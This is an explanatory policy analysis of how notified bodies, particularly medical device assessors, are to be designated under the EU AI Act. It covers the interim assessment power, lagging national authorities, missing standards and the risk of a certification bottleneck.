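To assess software that finds lung tumours in CT scans, a notified body for medical devices would need AIP 0111 for medical devices and probably AIH 0204 for images. If the software also weighs the patient's age and blood results, the body may need AIH 0201. If a generative model drafts the radiologist's report, AIH 0301 would apply as well. The body would benefit from considering its clients' next products before it fills in the form.

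If the unified procedure is available, the body applies to the authority that already designates it for medical devices. That authority also handles designation under the AI Act unless the member state has named another one. If the unified procedure is not available, the body files a separate application under the AI Act and attaches its medical device documents.

A notified body for medical devices probably has no accreditation certificate to attach to its application, because authorities in that field do not use accreditation to establish competence. It must therefore prove in other ways that it meets Article 31. Its existing documents should provide much of the evidence on independence and confidentiality. They may show much less about its expertise in AI, so the authority should ask who on the staff can judge whether the scans used to train the software resemble those of the patients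 it will be used to examine.

Suppose the authority notifies the body on 1 March 2028. Because the body has no accreditation certificate, the objection period lasts two months, so the body can start at the beginning of May if nobody objects. It keeps the identification number it already uses for medical devices.

The legislators could still change this route. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would also amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act. If medical devices followed machinery into Section B, a body that assessed only medical devices would no longer need an AI Act designation.

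### What existing bodies may do in the meantime

A notified body for medical devices may be able to assess high-risk AI before it is designated under the AI Act. Article 43(3), as amended, lets bodies notified under the Section A laws do so under their existing notification, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

A body has this power only if the authority has already checked it against four paragraphs of Article 31, as part of its notification under the product law. Two of these paragraphs concern independence, and the other two concern competence and staff. An authority that examined a medical device body in 2021 will have looked at its independence, but may never have asked whether its staff understood machine learning. On a strict reading, a body whose staff were not checked for this knowledge has no power to assess AI yet, while a looser reading would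 let it do so without that check.

The wording also leaves a gap. It gives these bodies the power to check AI systems against the Act's technical requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but the amended procedure includes an assessment of the provider's quality management system under the requirements in Section 3. The legislators probably meant the power to cover the whole procedure, since the sentence begins by referring to it.

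A bigger difficulty is when the power ends. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applications but no end date for the power. According to recital 18, part of the law's explanatory introduction, the power should last 18 months, from 27 July 2026 to late January 2028. The AI duties for these products do not begin until six months later.

| Period | If the power lasts 18 months | If it continues while an application is pending |
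|---|---|---|
| Until late January 2028 | Existing bodies may assess AI if they meet the condition | The same |
| February to July 2028 | Only designated bodies may assess AI | Bodies that applied in time may continue |
| From 2 August 2028 | Bodies still waiting for designation must turn AI clients away | They may work until the authority decides |

The recital's plain words support the 18-month reading, as does Annex XIV, which reserves assessments under the Act for designated bodies. A temporary power also makes sense as a way to get firms to apply and have their AI skills examined.

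But on this reading the power would expire before anybody had to use it. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for an early assessment, since a model already lawfully on sale before 2 August 2028 is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The 18 months would have made more sense under the original timetable, because the duties for these products would have begun in August 2027 and overlapped with the power for almost six months.

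The other reading relies on the article, which sets no end date. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from an article's provisions. This reading also fits the deadline, since bodies that apply in January 2028 are unlikely to get a decision within days. Its weakness is that a body could assess AI for years before a slow authority examines its AI expertise. Article 43(3) also does not specify what happens to a body whose application fails, although it would be strange if that body could continue assessing AI.

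The second reading seems better because it follows the binding text and gives the power a purpose. A court could still use the recital to decide what the article leaves open. A manufacturer planning to launch a new scan reader in autumn 2028 would therefore be safer with a body that is already designated.

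## Whether enough competent bodies will be ready

No reliable public figure shows how many notified bodies NANDO lists for the AI Act, or how many firms have applied. NANDO probably lists very few, because many member states were slow to appoint the authorities that handle applications.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a related law, offers a hint of how slowly lists of notified bodies fill. Its rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026, but NANDO still listed none under the Act on 8 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide. Three months is a short time, though, and the guide estimates that each designation takes months.

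Some firms are preparing. In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, accredited the German testing company DEKRA to assess biometric AI, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026), which called DEKRA the first firm to achieve this. DEKRA still needs designation before it can issue certificates under the Act. In recommendations addressed to legislators before the final deal on the Digital Omnibus, BSI, the British standards and certification group, wrote that it was investing in AI expertise and procedures (BSI, 2026).

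Both companies have subsidiaries in Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), along with AFNOR, DNV and Eurofins. These medical device assessors are the natural candidates to assess medical AI, but membership doesn't commit them to apply. Certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 are another group of candidates and are already partly qualified. No association, including TIC Council, which represents testing companies internationally, appears to have published how many of its members intend to apply.

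### Many states have no office to apply to

Member states had to appoint their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the AI Act, checked their progress on 17 June 2026.

| Status in June 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority appointed | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
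| Draft law, announcement or only one authority appointed | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority appointed | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

In June, Italy was the only one of the EU's five largest economies in the top group. Germany passed its law in July, which brings the group to at least ten countries.

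These numbers probably overstate readiness, because an authority that has been appointed may have nobody who can evaluate a body that assesses AI systems. Finland and Ireland have each appointed four notifying authorities, and Slovenia has appointed five. Each authority needs some knowledge of AI, though it may have only one or two applicants. Hungary appointed its national accreditation authority, which at least has experienced assessors.

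Delays in national legislation can hold up a firm that is otherwise ready, such as DEKRA. DEKRA was accredited in the Netherlands, so it will presumably seek designation there. In June the Dutch government had only a draft law, which would make ten sectoral authorities responsible for notification. DNV's Norwegian subsidiary had a different problem, since the AI Act did not yet apply in Norway.

A firm must apply in its home state, so it can't simply go to a faster authority. A large group may be able to apply through a subsidiary elsewhere. DEKRA, for example, has medical device bodies in both Germany and the Netherlands. A small firm in Greece has no such option. The association Team-NB warned in its April 2025 position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, that uneven national progress would distort competition between notified bodies.

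### Missing standards bring in more clients

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the AI Act standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated, reports that only the standard on quality management systems had appeared by October 2026. The others were still in development.

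This delay increases demand for notified bodies, because biometric providers can assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. For example, a company that sells emotion recognition software to shops will need an outside assessor unless the missing standards or specifications are available by December 2027.

Some manufacturers of ordinary products could also have to wait for a notified body. Toy law lets manufacturers check their own products if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards, but for a toy with high-risk AI they now need standards or specifications for the AI as well. Without these, a toy manufacturer that has never needed a notified body might need one in August 2028.

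Each assessment will also take longer without a standard, because the provider and the assessor have no agreed set of tests. The provider has to justify its own method, and the assessor has to decide whether that method is good enough before looking at the results. Team-NB expects more complex assessments for this reason.

### People who understand both AI and the product

Notified bodies disagree about how hard it will be to find competent staff. In April 2025 Team-NB expected its members to build capacity smoothly, because they had been assessing AI in medical devices for years. It saw administration as the greater challenge.

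BSI is less confident. It points out that authorities checked medical device bodies for staff who could assess medical devices, not AI-specific risks. The new subjects it lists include testing datasets, bias, logs and human oversight. BSI's view deserves more weight here because a company that wants a quick designation gains little by drawing attention to gaps in earlier checks.

Both positions are partly right. An assessor who has reviewed ten tumour detectors will know what a good clinical study looks like, but may never have asked whether a training set contains enough patients from a particular ethnic group, or whether a radiologist under time pressure would ever overrule the software.

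Authorities could make the shortage worse by requiring too many narrow specialists. In an October 2025 submission to the Commission, Team-NB warned that overly detailed qualification requirements would force notified bodies to employ a large staff (reported in Taylor 2025, *Euro Roundup*). This is a reasonable worry for a small firm that might have to hire a separate expert for every technology code. But uneven thresholds are the more likely problem for now, because Article 31 leaves the qualifications open.

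Notified bodies also need data, and even one with excellent engineers could struggle to test a product without it. To run its own tests on software that reads scans, a body needs good scans that the provider did not use in development. Team-NB's April 2025 paper described the shortage of independent, well-documented datasets as a practical obstacle. The European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for sharing health data, will not be fully running in time.

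### A market that could disappear

Assessing biometric systems may not be profitable. A firm has to fund an accreditation and hire specialists before it earns anything, and it cannot assess systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Once the missing standards are ready, many of its remaining clients can assess their own systems instead. A cautious firm might well decide to wait, even though providers will need assessors most in the months before the standards are ready.

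Demand for product assessments is uncertain too. In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of high-risk AI in products. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The definition also now excludes radio products that need an outside assessment only because of interference or use of the radio spectrum, provided those problems do not affect health and safety.

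The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which of the Act's requirements it will limit because a product law already gives equivalent protection. Until it decides, a notified body for medical devices can't know how much extra work an AI assessment will involve, which makes it hard to decide how many people to hire.

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. BSI argued that uncertainty about dates discourages investment and asked for fixed dates instead. The legislators set fixed dates but also postponed the duties. A firm that had prepared to serve biometric providers from August 2026 now has to wait another 16 months for the obligation that would bring in most of its clients.

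### What happened when medical device law changed

Notified bodies went through something similar when the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required every body in the field to obtain a new designation. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first designation, for BSI's British arm, came 14 months later. When the Regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, about 20 bodies had been designated under it, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

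A backlog followed. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications for certificates, but notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000. The Commission cited these figures in January 2023 when it proposed giving manufacturers more time. Legislators then extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

Designation should be faster under the AI Act than it was for medical devices, because only one state examines each body. For medical devices, experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in the examination. But medical device bodies were mostly proving skills they had used for decades, whereas many applicants under the AI Act will have to prove new ones.

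The backlog should also be smaller than it was for medical devices. Manufacturers had to obtain new certificates for devices that were already on sale, but the AI Act largely exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. That exemption will help less than it would for hip implants, because companies redesign software more often.

If the first AI designations also took 14 months, a firm that applied in Denmark this month would be ready in February 2028, two months after the biometric rules begin to apply. A medical device body that applied in March 2027 would be ready in May 2028 and would have three months to assess its clients' products before August. Only the fastest medical device applicant was designated in 14 months, but the medical device procedure was also more demanding. I would not use the figure to forecast a date, but it shows how little time there is to spare.

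### Team-NB's forecast and the final law

Team-NB has been warning of a shortage since early 2025. Medical device bodies already hold codes for the technologies they may assess, including software. In its April paper, Team-NB asked member states to coordinate designation and to have authorities extend the software codes to cover the AI Act's requirements. It thought full designation under the Act might take too long to produce enough bodies, but it was already worried that some officials considered extending the codes impossible.

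According to Instituto Pedro Nunes' *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, Team-NB made a joint submission in October 2025 with NBCG-Med, the official coordination group for medical device bodies. They asked the Commission to rely on existing notifications and to make authorities assess notified bodies uniformly. They also suggested compensation for the extra work that incomplete applications cause.

After the Council and Parliament reached their deal in 2026, Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". It argued that legislators had let almost two years go largely unused and then added only one more year. If designation procedures began in early 2027, less than two years would remain to designate the bodies and then assess the devices.

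An estimate of early 2027 looks too pessimistic for some countries. Team-NB said that procedures had to wait for both EU and national measures, but the final law supplied the list of codes and, according to its recitals, firms may apply at any time. A firm in Italy or Denmark, where an authority exists, should be able to apply now. The estimate may be optimistic for Belgium or Greece, which had not appointed an authority by June.

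The interim power for existing bodies resembles the shortcut that Team-NB wanted. It would help a great deal if it continued while applications were pending, but on the stricter reading it expires too early to help. Bodies that were never checked for AI skills may not have the power at all.

The single application currently helps even less with medical devices because, as BSI points out, the Medical Device Regulation limits applications to activities under that Regulation. Medical device bodies can still save some time by reusing old documents, but the law does little about the late standards or the differences between national authorities.

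Team-NB therefore seems right to predict bottlenecks, but "failed implementation" is probably too strong. Hospitals can keep using the scan readers they have, and manufacturers can keep selling existing models. The shortage would mainly delay new products and major redesigns, which could still harm patients who would have benefited from them. If the delays became serious, legislators might well postpone the rules again, as they did for medical devices in 2023.

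### What the testing companies want

BSI wants authorities to treat designation under the AI Act as an extension of an existing designation, and to examine only the new AI skills. This would save work without lowering the standard, provided the authorities do examine those skills. Although BSI wanted fixed dates for its clients' duties, it wanted flexibility on its own designation. It opposed the 18-month deadline for existing bodies to apply, saying that this could lead to rushed applications, but the legislators kept a deadline.

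They did accept BSI's request to let notified bodies examine the datasets behind AI in products. BSI had warned that bias and gaps in the data might otherwise go unnoticed.

TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, has put more emphasis on public enforcement. In its July press release *KI-MIG* (2026), it welcomed Germany's plan to concentrate market surveillance of AI in the Bundesnetzagentur and called for a rapid build-up of capacity. Testing companies have a commercial reason to want strong regulators, since a certificate is worth more if regulators catch companies that don't have one.

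All these organisations sell assessments or represent companies that do. Warnings of a shortage help them argue for easier designation, and Team-NB's members would directly receive the compensation it requests. However, the evidence that national authorities are late comes from the Future of Life Institute, which does not sell assessments, and the medical device backlog also supports the warnings.

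### The manufacturers' alternative

Medical device manufacturers and their association, MedTech Europe, instead asked legislators to move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that the AI Act would no longer apply to them directly. They argued mainly that the Act duplicates medical device law, which already requires risk management, evidence of performance and monitoring after sale. A notified body also already checks most medical software.

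The move would also have eased the shortage more than the single application or the interim power, because medical device bodies would not have needed a separate AI Act designation. But protection against AI risks would have depended on how quickly and fully the Commission wrote the requirements into medical device law.

BSI opposed the move, arguing that it would fragment the rules and reduce the role of standards and notified bodies. The last point also concerns BSI's own business. Team-NB was more neutral about the effect on developers, saying they would face the same requirements either way.

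The legislators moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. They offered manufacturers some relief from duplication through the limits the Commission must set by August 2027. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules, and request standards that cover both.

RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reported that panellists at a Barcelona conference in November 2026 were still calling for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products. The proposed reform of medical device law could still move those devices to Section B, so a body that pays for an AI Act designation in 2027 may later no longer need it.
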